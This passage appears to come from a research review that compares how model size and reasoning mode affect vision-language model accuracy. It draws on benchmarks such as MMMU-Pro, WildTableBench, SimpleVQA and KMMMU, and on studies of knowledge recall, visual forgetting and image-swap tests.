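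Some wrong answers reflect output limits or formatting rather than ability. Vals AI allows 8,192 output tokens by default and 16,384 for reasoning models, and a program extracts the final letter from the text. If a model reaches the limit before giving a letter, or formats the letter in a way the program can't parse, the question is marked wrong. This is the most likely explanation for some unexpectedly low scores on the leaderboard. Qwen 3.5 Plus scores 22.77%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while Qwen 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scores 81.91%. Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking scores 46.07%, and Grok 4.5 scores 21 points below Grok 4.3.

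Long outputs alone can't explain the Qwen result, because Qwen 3.6 Plus used nearly as many tokens per question and scored 84.16%. Vals AI also runs every model at temperature zero, which means the model always picks the most likely token, and this may cause some models to repeat themselves. Qwen warns that the 2B version of Qwen3.5 is prone to thinking loops that never reach an answer, and recommends a limit of 32,768 tokens for most questions, twice what Vals AI allows.

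Reasoning models write more than non-reasoning models, so they reach the output limit more often, as seems to have happened in the unfinished mathematics solutions that Lee and colleagues inspected. Non-reasoning models can also lose points by ignoring the requested format, and small models do this more often. Either problem could create or hide a gain of two or three points, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence unless the evaluator also counts missing answers.

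### The opposite pattern on WildTableBench

Reasoning helps small models most on MMMU-Pro, but *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with the same family. The benchmark has 928 questions about 402 photographs, scans and screenshots of real tables, including timetables, financial statements and medical reports. Not all the questions are at expert level, but like the trial balance problem from MMMU, they require a model to find the right cells and then work something out. They have no answer options, so lucky guesses are rare. Every model is told to solve the question step by step, and GPT-5.2 marks the answers, agreeing with human judgments about 96% of the time.

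| Qwen3-VL | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 5.8 | 4.1 | −1.7 |
| 4B | 7.9 | 7.7 | −0.2 |
| 8B | 9.9 | 14.7 | 4.8 |
| 32B | 24.5 | 28.2 | 3.7 |
| 235B-A22B | 25.2 | 34.7 | 9.5 |

The loss at 2B is about 16 questions and could be chance. The gain at 235B is more than four times its standard error. In log-odds, the gain is about 0.45 at both 8B and 235B but 0.19 at 32B, so the data fit a threshold between 4B and 8B better than a steady rise with size. Reasoning doesn't help the two smallest models here, which still contrasts with MMMU-Pro, where the smallest model gains the most.

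The benefit of size also depends on reasoning in these results. The 235B model beats the 32B model by 0.7 points without reasoning and by 6.5 points with it. Reasoning helps the 235B model most on hypothetical questions, such as what a total would be after removing certain rows, where its accuracy rises from 21.3% to 39.3%. Its accuracy also rises, from 22.8% to 37.9%, on questions that only ask for the contents of given cells. Finding cell G11 in a dense spreadsheet means counting along rows and columns, and long reasoning may help a model keep count.

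Changing only the reasoning setting also raises the scores of larger models from other companies. Turning reasoning on adds 15.4 points for Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and raising Gemini 3 Flash from minimal to high reasoning effort adds 7.8 points.

### When the gains add up

For each benchmark, the table below shows the gains over the smallest model without reasoning from switching to the largest model, adding reasoning, and doing both. If size and reasoning fixed entirely separate errors, the gain from doing both would equal the sum of the other two gains.

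| Benchmark | Sizes | Size alone | Reasoning alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 2B to 235B | 31.6 | 6.0 | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| KorMedMCQA-V | 4B to 32B | 30.8 | 20.2 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| WildTableBench | 2B to 235B | 19.4 | −1.7 | 17.7 | 28.9 |

On both exams, using a larger model and turning on reasoning together raises accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains. On the medical exam, this is partly because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the sum would put the model at 96.7%. Adding the gains in log-odds, which accounts for that limit, predicts 88%, still above the 83.7% the model reached. So size and reasoning partly fix the same errors. On MMMU-Pro, the overlap depends on which model sizes are compared. Between 4B and 32B, size adds 12.1 points, reasoning adds 3.8, and the two together add 14.9, only 1 point less than the sum.

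The gains from size and reasoning should overlap on questions that a model can solve either by doing more in each step or by taking more steps. Once either change makes such a question solvable, adding the other cannot further improve accuracy on it.

On WildTableBench, using a larger model and reasoning mode together gains 11 points more than the sum of their separate gains. The reasoning is only as good as the numbers the model reads from the table. Suppose a question requires ten cells, and the model reads each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It reads all ten correctly 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If better reasoning raises its chance of handling those numbers correctly from 50% to 80%, its accuracy rises from 5% to 9%. If a larger model reads each cell correctly 95% of the time, it reads all ten correctly 60% of the time, and the same improvement in reasoning raises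 accuracy from 30% to 48%.

Huang and colleagues find that accuracy falls as questions involve more cells. Qwen3-VL-2B with reasoning scores 11.6% on questions about one cell and 1.3% on those about more than thirty. Gemini 3 Pro falls from 83.7% to 57.3%. Its accuracy would fall much further if errors were independent, so the example exaggerates how fast misreadings build up.

Small models may also make poor use of long reasoning for causes unrelated to reading cells. On KorMedMCQA-V, reasoning adds 3.4 points to the score of the 3B model in Mistral's Ministral 3 family and 16.2 points to that of the 14B model. Qwen3-VL shows the opposite pattern on the same exam with the same prompt. Within Qwen3.5, reasoning raises the 2B model's score on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions with images, from 19.1% to 26.9%, but lowers the 0.8B model's from 25.3% to 17.1%.

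Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar dependence on size outside exams. They tested whether models answer questions about a picture in the units used in the user's country. Telling Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 31B to work out the user's background first nearly closed the gap between knowing the country and using its units, but a clear gap remained in the smaller models of both families.

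The model size at which reasoning starts to improve accuracy therefore differs by family. Qwen3-VL-4B gains 20 points from reasoning on the medical exam, whereas Ministral 3 at 3B gains little. Qwen3-VL-4B's gain may come from the Qwen Team training its small models on the outputs of much stronger ones. On WildTableBench, however, Qwen3-VL-4B gains nothing. Reasoning seems to help only when a model is skilled enough at the task for its intermediate steps to be right more often than not, and the number of parameters this takes depends on both the task and the training.

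## Missing knowledge: whether size or reasoning supplies it

Reasoning can make up for a smaller model on some questions, but it should help much less when the answer is an arbitrary fact. One KMMMU question shows a passage from the rules under South Korea's Mountainous Districts Management Act that sets limits for permits to quarry soil and stone, with two numbers left blank. The options pair an average slope of 45° or 35° with a gradient of 1:0.5 or 1:0.4 for the cut face. The answer is 35° and 1:0.5, and the image gives no clue to it. A model that has stored neither number has a one-in-four chance of answering correctly, and a model that has stored one of them has a one-in-two chance. Longer reasoning improves those odds only if the model can infer something from similar rules.

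### What reasoning can add

A model without a search tool produces every step from its parameters, the question and the image, plus some randomness in choosing words. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such steps can contribute. Write F for the missing fact, W for the parameters, Q for the question with its image and C for the chain of reasoning. Then

I(F; W, Q, C) = I(F; W, Q)

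where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The chain adds no information about the fact beyond what the parameters and the question already contain.

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, and reasoning helps with that. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on text-only factual questions, most of which need a single step. They ran each model with reasoning on and off, sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised that rate for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B.

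Some of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a single try was still higher than with reasoning off, at 26.2% versus 20.6% on one test and 55.4% versus 45.7% on the other. The content of the reasoning mattered more. The model tended to write down related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve, and giving it a short list of those facts with reasoning off recovered most of the gain. Writing down facts can also mislead a model, since reasoning chains containing an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

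*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as stored if a model can complete the Wikipedia passage that contains it, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. That smaller share could come from inference, or from stored facts that the test missed. The strongest models failed to recall about 30% of the facts directly, but only 11% to 12% with thinking. However, these facts came from Wikipedia, and a Korean quarrying rule is probably much rarer in training data.

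### Why a larger model may store more

Better training can't compress arbitrary facts the way it compresses skills, so storing more of them takes more parameters. Earlier measurements suggest a capacity of two to four bits per parameter. At that rate, an extra billion parameters could hold roughly 220 to 440 million facts of nine bits each, if they stored nothing else. A fact must also appear many times in training for a model to memorize it. Li cites an estimate that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

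Developers also choose which facts a model sees often. The Qwen Team, for example, sampled images of prominent real-world things, such as landmarks, plants and vehicles, more heavily than images of obscure ones. Training choices like this may explain why models of equal size differ in what they recall. *Predictable Confabulations* reports that recall rises with the logarithm of size from 1B to 405B parameters, but that Llama models recall more than the common trend predicts for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models less. A larger model should therefore know more than a smaller one from the same family, but not necessarily more than a smaller one from another company.

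### SimpleVQA by size and mode

SimpleVQA tests factual recall about images. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* has scores for all six Qwen3-VL sizes and for several closed models. The middle column covers models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.7 | 43.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.0 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
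| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2 | 49.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 52.7 | 54.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.9 | 55.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 63.0 | 61.3 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.0 | 46.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 56.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 | 63.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.9 | 65.4 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL gains 22.3 points from 2B to 235B. The image encoder stays the same size from 8B upward, so the 12.8-point gain over that range probably comes from the language model. From 32B to 235B, recall keeps improving while the exam score levels off, with gains of 6.1 points on SimpleVQA and 2.8 on MMMU-Pro. Storage can't be the whole explanation, because the 32B model beats the 30B-A3B model by 4.2 points with nearly the same total parameters. SimpleVQA also requires a model to recognize what the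 image shows, and extra computation per token may help with that.

Reasoning makes little difference to Qwen3-VL's scores. The reasoning version scores higher at three sizes and lower at the other three, always by less than three points, and the average difference is a quarter of a point. This fits the claim that reasoning adds no facts.

The GPT-5 models are evidence against a strong version of that claim. High effort adds five to seven points at every tier, and GPT-5 mini at high effort matches the full GPT-5 at minimal effort. Most likely, these models store facts that they fail to recall without reasoning, although minimal effort may also lower their scores for other reasons.

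It is less clear why Qwen3-VL doesn't benefit in the same way, since Qwen3-32B, a text model of the same generation, clearly did. Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a single model, while Qwen3-VL's two versions had different training. The reasoning version may recall stored facts better, but it may also have lost some facts or some skill at recognizing images during its extra training. Counting a question as solved if any of up to 100 answers is right also gives reasoning more chances to show a benefit than scoring a single answer does.

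### Korean laws and standards

KMMMU-Local, the 300 questions that depend on local Korean knowledge, is a harder test of missing knowledge. Lee and colleagues compared scores on these questions with scores on the other 3,166.

| Qwen3-VL | Local, without reasoning | Local, with reasoning | Other, without reasoning | Other, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27.11 | not tested | 24.33 | not tested |
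| 30B-A3B | 22.00 | 26.67 | 30.16 | 36.32 |
| 32B | 26.22 | 28.33 | 36.56 | 38.70 |
| 235B-A22B | 27.11 | 30.22 | 40.62 | 43.18 |

The 8B and 235B models both score 27.11% on the local questions, but the 235B model leads by 16.3 points on the others. If size supplied the missing facts, a model with 29 times the parameters should have stored more Korean law. The result therefore counts against size as well as reasoning.

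Reasoning adds 4.7, 2.1 and 3.1 points on the local questions, about as much as it adds on the others. A score near 27% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so each of these gains could be due to chance. Still, if reasoning were useless for missing knowledge, one would expect it to help less on the local questions. It may help the model rule out implausible options or recall rules that it has only partly learned.

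Subject matter does not explain the low scores on Korean-specific questions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B answers 23.2% of these questions correctly in Business & Public, compared with 69.5% of the others. In Law & Ethics, it scores 27.6% and 65.2%. The two scores are nearly equal in Engineering (31.1% and 31.4%), perhaps because knowing the local standard matters less there. After adjusting for the mix of subjects, Lee and colleagues estimate that the model scores 13.4 points lower overall on Korean-specific questions (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 19.3).

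All eleven models in the comparison score between 22% and 30% on the local subset, close to guessing. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B, a small Korean model, gets 24.2%. With scores this low, the 235B model could know somewhat more Korean law than the 8B model without scoring clearly higher. KMMMU's filtering would also have removed the better-known rules, but the same filter applied to the other questions, and larger models still did much better on those. Most plausibly, even the 235B model has stored few of the facts the local questions require.

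Other models do have much of this knowledge. On 200 Korean-specific questions, GPT-5 scored 42.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 58.0%. Both models' sizes are unknown, so these scores don't show whether more parameters or more Korean training data made the difference. Gemini 3 Flash is Google's cheaper tier, so its lead over the full GPT-5 suggests training data matters a lot.

### The translation test

Trouble reading Korean does not appear to be the main cause of the low scores on Korean questions. When Lee and colleagues translated the text and answer options of the 200 questions into English and left the images unchanged, GPT-5's score fell from 42.5% to 29.0% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%.

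| Outcome on 200 questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 52 | 78 |
| Right only in Korean | 33 | 38 |
| Right only in English | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong in both | 109 | 82 |

If language made no difference, GPT-5 would produce a split as lopsided as 33 to 6 only about once in 70,000 tries. Lee and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in local knowledge that current models do not yet encode. The result rules out trouble with Korean text as the main cause, but it doesn't show that the models lack the facts. The 33 questions that GPT-5 got right only in Korean must include many for which it had stored the fact but could not retrieve it from the English wording. A Korean legal term is a better cue than an English paraphrase for a rule that the model learned in Korean. Translation also leaves an English question beside a Korean image, so the model has to match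 terms across languages. The questions that a model got wrong in both languages are more likely to involve facts it never stored.

On the vehicle question, Qwen3-VL-235B seems to have lost such a cue in its own working by translating two Korean legal terms into one English expression. After that, its reasoning could not distinguish the two categories. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work finding that multilingual models often translate questions into a preferred language, which introduces errors. Their prompt let models reason in any language, so a longer chain of reasoning in English could make this problem worse. Asking the model to keep official terms in Korean would be a simple way to test this.

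### Open and closed models on MMGist

MMGist gives less direct evidence, from comparing eight large open models with ten closed ones. The closed models lead by an average of 16.5 points on expert knowledge, but by only 3.7 on documents and 2.9 on spatial tasks.

That pattern would fit a shortage of stored facts in the open models, which range in size from 10B to 38B. But the closed models are not just larger models. They include cheap tiers such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 31.6% on expert knowledge, below the open models' average of 38.7%. The open group includes older models such as Ovis2-16B, which scores 25.0%. Yuan and colleagues also set the closed models to medium reasoning effort where they could, so reasoning may account for some of the gap.

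Comparing two models from the same developer and generation removes some of these differences. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.6-Plus leads its open Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 11.3 points on expert knowledge (64.4% against 53.1%), 7.0 on medical questions, 3.3 on documents and 2.1 on spatial tasks. The gap is again widest on expert knowledge, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how large Qwen3.6-Plus is.

Among the open models, whose sizes are known, those above 10B beat smaller ones by 13.6 points on expert knowledge, 11.3 on documents and 16.3 on spatial tasks. Closed models, by contrast, lead mainly on knowledge. If size explains that lead, its benefits must level off earlier for documents and spatial tasks than for facts. The averages are compatible with this but don't establish it. They also don't isolate factual knowledge, because expert questions require calculation too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beats Qwen3.5-27B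 by 11.4 points on expert knowledge with only a third more parameters, a gap too large to attribute to storing more facts.

### Giving the model the missing fact

The most direct test would be to give a model the relevant page of a textbook or statute and count how many of its wrong answers become right. Lee and colleagues mention that retrieval and tool use might change KMMMU scores, but they did not test either. MMMU's human test-takers had textbooks while the models did not, so the comparison between people and models partly reflects the difference between open-book and closed-book performance.

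*MMKB-RAG* (Ling, An and Guo, 2025) tests retrieval, which means fetching documents and adding them to the question, on encyclopedic questions about images. Its method uses the model's estimate of its own knowledge to guide the search and filter the results. This improves performance by 8.1% on one question set, InfoSeek, but by only 0.4% on another, E-VQA. These gains are for one retrieval method, may not be relative to a model with no documents, and don't come from exams, so they don't show what share of exam errors missing facts cause.

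The error counts suggest that a perfect reference book would help Gemini 3.1 Pro answer at most about six more of every 100 MMGist questions, the number it misses for lack of knowledge. The book would recover all six only if the labels are right and the model made no further mistakes. The benefit could be far larger on KMMMU-Local, where published rules contain answers such as the quarrying limits.

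Retrieval can also bring in the wrong fact. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) warns that searching with an image can return evidence that looks similar but means something else. This is a particular risk for technical drawings, where a "local projection" and a "partial projection" look much alike. On the vehicle question, a model that had already merged the two legal categories would probably run a text search for the wrong one and find a genuine rule that doesn't apply.

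## Misread images: whether size or reasoning corrects them

A model that misreads an image, unlike one that lacks a fact, still has the correct information in its input. For example, if it misread retained earnings as $6,000, it could go back to the trial balance and read $4,200, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so. Several experiments since 2025 have tested whether models correct their misreadings this way, and others have tested whether a larger language model reads the same image better.

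### Stopping the reasoning early

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three open reasoning models at a comma, full stop or line break in their reasoning and prompted them to answer at once. They did this at many points to plot accuracy against the share of the reasoning completed, from 0% (a direct answer) to 100%. They used two benchmarks that mainly test reasoning, MathVerse and LogicVista, and two that depend more on seeing, MMStar and HallusionBench.

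Accuracy rises early in the reasoning chain, then flattens and sometimes falls. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ends more than two points below its peak, which cancels almost all the gain from reasoning.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1. Perception errors made up 55.23% and logical errors 33.05%, which leaves about 12% for missing knowledge. The perception share is far higher than the 22.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMGist, but Vision-R1 is a much weaker model. Tian and colleagues classed 32.35% of the perception errors, or about 18 of every 100 wrong answers, as recoverable, meaning the model had given the right answer at at least one earlier stopping point. They think the model reads the image correctly at first in these cases, and longer reasoning then causes the mistake.

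The recoverable share probably overstates the harm. It counts an error as recoverable if any one of several attempts succeeds, and Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. HallusionBench uses yes-or-no questions, so changing a wrong answer always makes it right. On a question with four options, one random guess would "recover" 25% of errors and two would recover 44%. Stopping early also loses answers that the model gets right only after reasoning in full, which the recoverable share does not count. The drop of a little over two points is a better estimate because it includes both gains and losses. It is still slightly too high, since nobody knows in advance where the peak will be.

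### Visual forgetting

Tian and colleagues blame the late decline on what they call visual forgetting. Before writing each new token, the model spreads its attention over everything already in its input, as a set of weights that add up to one. The image tokens stay the same in number while the text keeps growing, so they have to share the weight with more and more words. Suppose an image takes 600 tokens and the question 100, and every token gets equal weight. The image then receives 86% of the attention at the start:

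600 / (600 + 100) = 0.86

After 2,300 tokens of reasoning, it receives 20%:

600 / (600 + 100 + 2,300) = 0.20

Vision-R1's attention to the image fell to almost nothing by the end of its reasoning on the MathVerse question that Tian and colleagues plot.

A decline in attention to the image does not necessarily reduce accuracy, since a model that has already copied the figures it needs from a table into its working has less need to attend to the table. To test whether it does, Tian and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at four roughly evenly spaced points and inserted either the image again, which they call visual replay, or a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both sharply raised attention to the image and lessened the late decline in accuracy. Visual replay worked better, with final accuracy about 1.5 points above ordinary reasoning, averaged over the models and benchmarks.

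That is a small gain for a model family in which more than half of the errors start with the image, and it suggests that forgetting causes some perception errors but not most of them. Showing the image again passes it through the same encoder, so a digit that was blurred the first time will be blurred again. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) examines the failures of a model trained to re-examine images as it reasons. It argues that when perception is inadequate, reprocessing the image is unlikely to recover the missing evidence, and a stronger vision encoder would help more than a more elaborate reasoning strategy.

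Training can do somewhat better than replay. Tian and colleagues trained a 7B model by inserting true and false claims about the image into its chain of reasoning and rewarding it for judging them correctly. It scored 2 to 4 points higher on average than strong baselines.

### When a model writes that it will check the figure

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they actually do. They built 800 pairs of images that look almost the same but lead to different answers, 200 of them from MMMU-Pro questions. After a model has reasoned about one image, the researchers replace it with the other, add a sentence about checking the image again, and let the model continue. A model that re-reads the image should notice that its earlier reasoning no longer fits.

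Most models did not adjust when one image was swapped for another. Qwen3-VL-235B with reasoning answers 88.8% of the questions correctly when it sees only the second image, but 34.1% after a swap. The reasoning versions did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, lost 48.3 points with reasoning and 17.9 without. The 235B reasoning model's accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user message in a new turn told it to check the image again, so the failure was not an inability to read the image.

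Nobody swaps the picture during a real exam, so these losses don't measure how many exam answers go wrong this way. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, come closer to the ordinary case. They used the same image pairs, but kept only those where the model answered both images correctly when it saw them separately. Their visual update rate is the share of replies that give the right answer for the current image, and their prior-answer rate is the share that repeat the answer to the earlier image. They also collected errors that the models made on the original benchmarks, with no swap, and measured how many the models corrected on a second attempt, with the faulty working either left in place or removed.

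| Qwen3-VL | Visual update rate | Prior-answer rate | Own errors corrected, working kept | Own errors corrected, working removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B without reasoning | 49.5 | 27.6 | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| 8B with reasoning | 15.8 | 56.2 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| 32B without reasoning | 59.0 | 19.6 | 42.3 | 61.4 |
| 32B with reasoning | 31.8 | 47.2 | 25.6 | 52.0 |

The reasoning versions relied less on the new image and repeated the old answer at least twice as often as the non-reasoning versions. Fan and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, which is short for a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. Unfinished replies probably don't explain the gap, though, because the share of replies that matched neither answer, between 21% and 28%, differed little between the two versions.

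The two right-hand columns matter more for exams, because the errors in them are the models' own. All four models' correction rates were 18 to 26 points lower when their earlier working stayed in view. About half of the errors disappeared when the model started afresh. Some of those corrections are luck, and a fresh start would also turn some right answers into wrong ones, but the result shows how many errors a model can avoid when it stops building on them.

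A model fails to correct a misread image mainly because of the observations it has already written down. Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences in the earlier reasoning that recorded observations, quantities and deductions. Across 16 models, the visual update rate was 44 points higher than when they deleted the same amount of other text. Deleting only the final answer had little effect. Models also repeated the old answer more often when their reasoning was longer, from 31% for the shortest quarter of the chains to 46% for the longest. The KMMMU fault tree fits this account, since the reasoning version based its answer on a gate it had misread at the start.

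Fan and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They asked the question again in a new turn and blocked the model from attending to its earlier reasoning while it answered. Across five Qwen models, the visual update rate rose from 35.3% to 53.6% and the prior-answer rate fell from 39.2% to 3.7%. But 17.6% of the replies that had been right became wrong.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often thinking and ordinary versions of models show particular faults on ordinary benchmark questions. On MMMU, thinking versions neglect the image less often than ordinary versions (30.6% against 43.5%) but invent visual details slightly more often (20.8% against 17.9%). The swap experiments test only whether a model revises a reading it has already written down. Together, the results suggest that a reasoning model uses the image more than its counterpart does, but is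 less likely to revise its first interpretation.

### How much extra effort adds on visual questions

All the models in these experiments are open. For the strongest closed models, the best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning brought far smaller gains there than on text and symbolic tasks. This agrees with MMGist, where perception scores barely changed between low and high reasoning effort.

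The 73% figure doesn't carry over to expert exams. When questions need no specialist knowledge and little calculation, models have few ways to fail other than misreading the picture. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had missed in four tries, so the set is skewed toward the kinds of questions those models got wrong.

Their repeated trials reveal more about how the models fail. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and solved every group of related questions when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%. So the strongest models are seldom completely unable to read these pictures. More often their reading varies between attempts, and a single longer attempt seems to reduce that variation less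 than one might hope.

Small models can reason at length about an unclear image without reaching an answer. *You Only Think Once* (2026) uses MathVision's mathematics problems to test six models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. When Qwen3.5-2B finishes thinking, it is right 62.2% of the time, and the 4B version 76.3%. Both are more accurate than when they answer directly, although finished chains probably come from the easier questions. Many chains never finish, and at every model size, more fail to finish when the problem appears only in the image. In stalled chains, the models keep returning to crowded labels, small right-angle marks and fine grid lines without getting a sharper view of them.

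*ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to reason at length only when the image supports it. During training, the method uses attention to the image tokens to estimate how strongly each attempt draws on the image. If attention is strong, it rewards longer reasoning when the answer is wrong, more so on hard problems, and shorter reasoning when the answer is right. If attention is weak, it never rewards extra length, because more steps would only elaborate on an unreliable reading. The paper reports a better balance of accuracy and length for 3B and 7B models. Attention is a rough guide, though, because a model can attend closely to the retained earnings row and still misread the number.

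### Where reasoning does help

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings, because reasoning helped on its visual tasks at every level of difficulty. It contains about 19,000 multiple-choice tasks made from photographs, with almost no text to give hints. At Level 1, the model picks which of four image fragments or scenes completes a partly hidden photograph. Level 2 shows a three-by-three grid with one picture missing, in which a single property, such as color, number or orientation, follows a rule. At Level 3, several properties change at once. Random guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy without and with thinking, or at low and high effort for GPT-5.

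| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4 → 32.6 | 47.0 → 49.8 | 32.9 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 23.9 → 29.2 | 26.7 → 39.2 | 25.2 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.2 → 28.2 | 24.1 → 37.2 | 23.5 → 26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 23.6 → 31.2 | 28.3 → 46.8 | 24.0 → 31.4 |

Thinking raises every score except MiMo-VL's at Level 3. The open models gain most at Level 2, by 12 to 19 points. Written steps should help there, since the model has to list what each picture shows and then find a rule. Level 1 comes closest to testing perception alone, and thinking raises the open models' scores there from chance to about 30%. Five people averaged about 91% on tasks of this kind.

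Malagurski Törtei and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a correct reading of the images by rewriting the grids as text, with each picture described in a phrase such as "3 blue globes". Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.0% at Level 2 and from 34.4% to 66.0% at Level 3, whereas high reasoning effort had added less than three points at either level. The comparison somewhat favors the text version, because the descriptions name only the properties that matter. It still suggests that most of GPT-5's errors at Level 2 came from failing to extract information from the pictures, though the model got about a third of the Level 3 questions wrong even with the text descriptions.

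Results for single properties support this. When asked about one picture in a grid, GPT-5 named the color correctly 97.6% of the time and the number of objects 94.2%, but the orientation only 49.6%. On the simplest grids, where each row shares one value, it scored 96% for color and 22% for orientation. The rule is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the model read each property. Longer reasoning can't apply the rule reliably when the model misreads about half of the orientations.

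Two other changes raised scores more than reasoning effort did. Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on a side raised GPT-5's accuracy by 11.3 points at Level 1, 6.2 at Level 2 and 8.4 at Level 3. Training a 3B Qwen model on 100,000 examples of each Level 1 task raised its Level 1 average from 24.5% to 43.7%, more than any model in the table gained from thinking at that level.

### Shrinking the language model

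Even if longer reasoning seldom corrects a misread image, a larger model might avoid the misreading. Comparing small and large models usually doesn't test this cleanly, because developers often change the image encoder and the training along with the size. Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, changed only the language model. They attached Qwen3 models of 8B, 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters to the same image encoder, with the same kind of connector, and trained each combination on the same images and questions.

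Shrinking the language model from 8B to 0.6B hurt perception more than knowledge, even though the image encoder stayed the same. Performance fell by 48% on grounding, which means locating the object that a phrase describes, and by 38% on judging which images look most alike. It barely changed on ScienceQA, which tests knowledge, or on GQA, which asks general questions about pictures. In general, the more a task depended on having the image, the more performance fell.

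The ScienceQA result on knowledge differs from Qwen3-VL's scores on SimpleVQA, which rise steadily with size. This may be because ScienceQA covers school science, and those facts probably appear many times in even a very small model's training data.

A model can fail a visual task by extracting the wrong details or by reasoning badly about the right ones, so Endo and Yeung-Levy separated the two steps. A language model first turns each question into an instruction to describe the relevant parts of the image. For the trial balance, the instruction could be to list the balances for retained earnings, revenue, dividends and expenses. One of the vision-language models serves as the perception module and writes down those details. A text-only model, the reasoning module, then answers from that description without receiving the image. If the description gives retained earnings as $6,000, the perception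 module made the error. This setup lets the researchers shrink either module while keeping the other at 8B.

Cutting the perception module from 8B to 0.6B lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on tasks like those in its training, and by 7 points on MMStar, which it had not trained on. Shrinking the reasoning module lowered accuracy by about as much. Even on MMStar's logical reasoning questions, the sizes of the two modules mattered about equally.

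Part of a model's apparent visual ability therefore depends on its language model. The encoder produces the same visual tokens whatever the size of the language model, but a small one is worse at picking out the tokens a question needs. A small perception module may also lose points by describing poorly what it has found, and Endo and Yeung-Levy acknowledge that it is hard to put every relevant detail into words.

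The researchers suspect that the loss comes from both the size of models and how they learn to see. Training on many kinds of visual question requires a model to learn many separate skills, and a small model has room for fewer. The loss shrank when they trained the perception modules further on a single skill, writing captions for 950,000 images. When an 8B reasoner worked from their descriptions, the 0.6B and 1.7B caption-trained modules beat models of the same sizes that answered directly. The researchers then trained modules to extract only the details that a question calls for and let the reasoner work step by step. The smaller version of this system outperformed an earlier two-stage system with a perception module about 12 times as large and a reasoning module 41 times as large.

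This evidence covers only models up to 8B, and Qwen3-VL's MMMU-Pro scores also rise most steeply below that size. Part of that rise may therefore come from reading the image better, although the smallest Qwen3-VL models also have a smaller encoder.

### Qwen3-VL on BLINK and OCRBench

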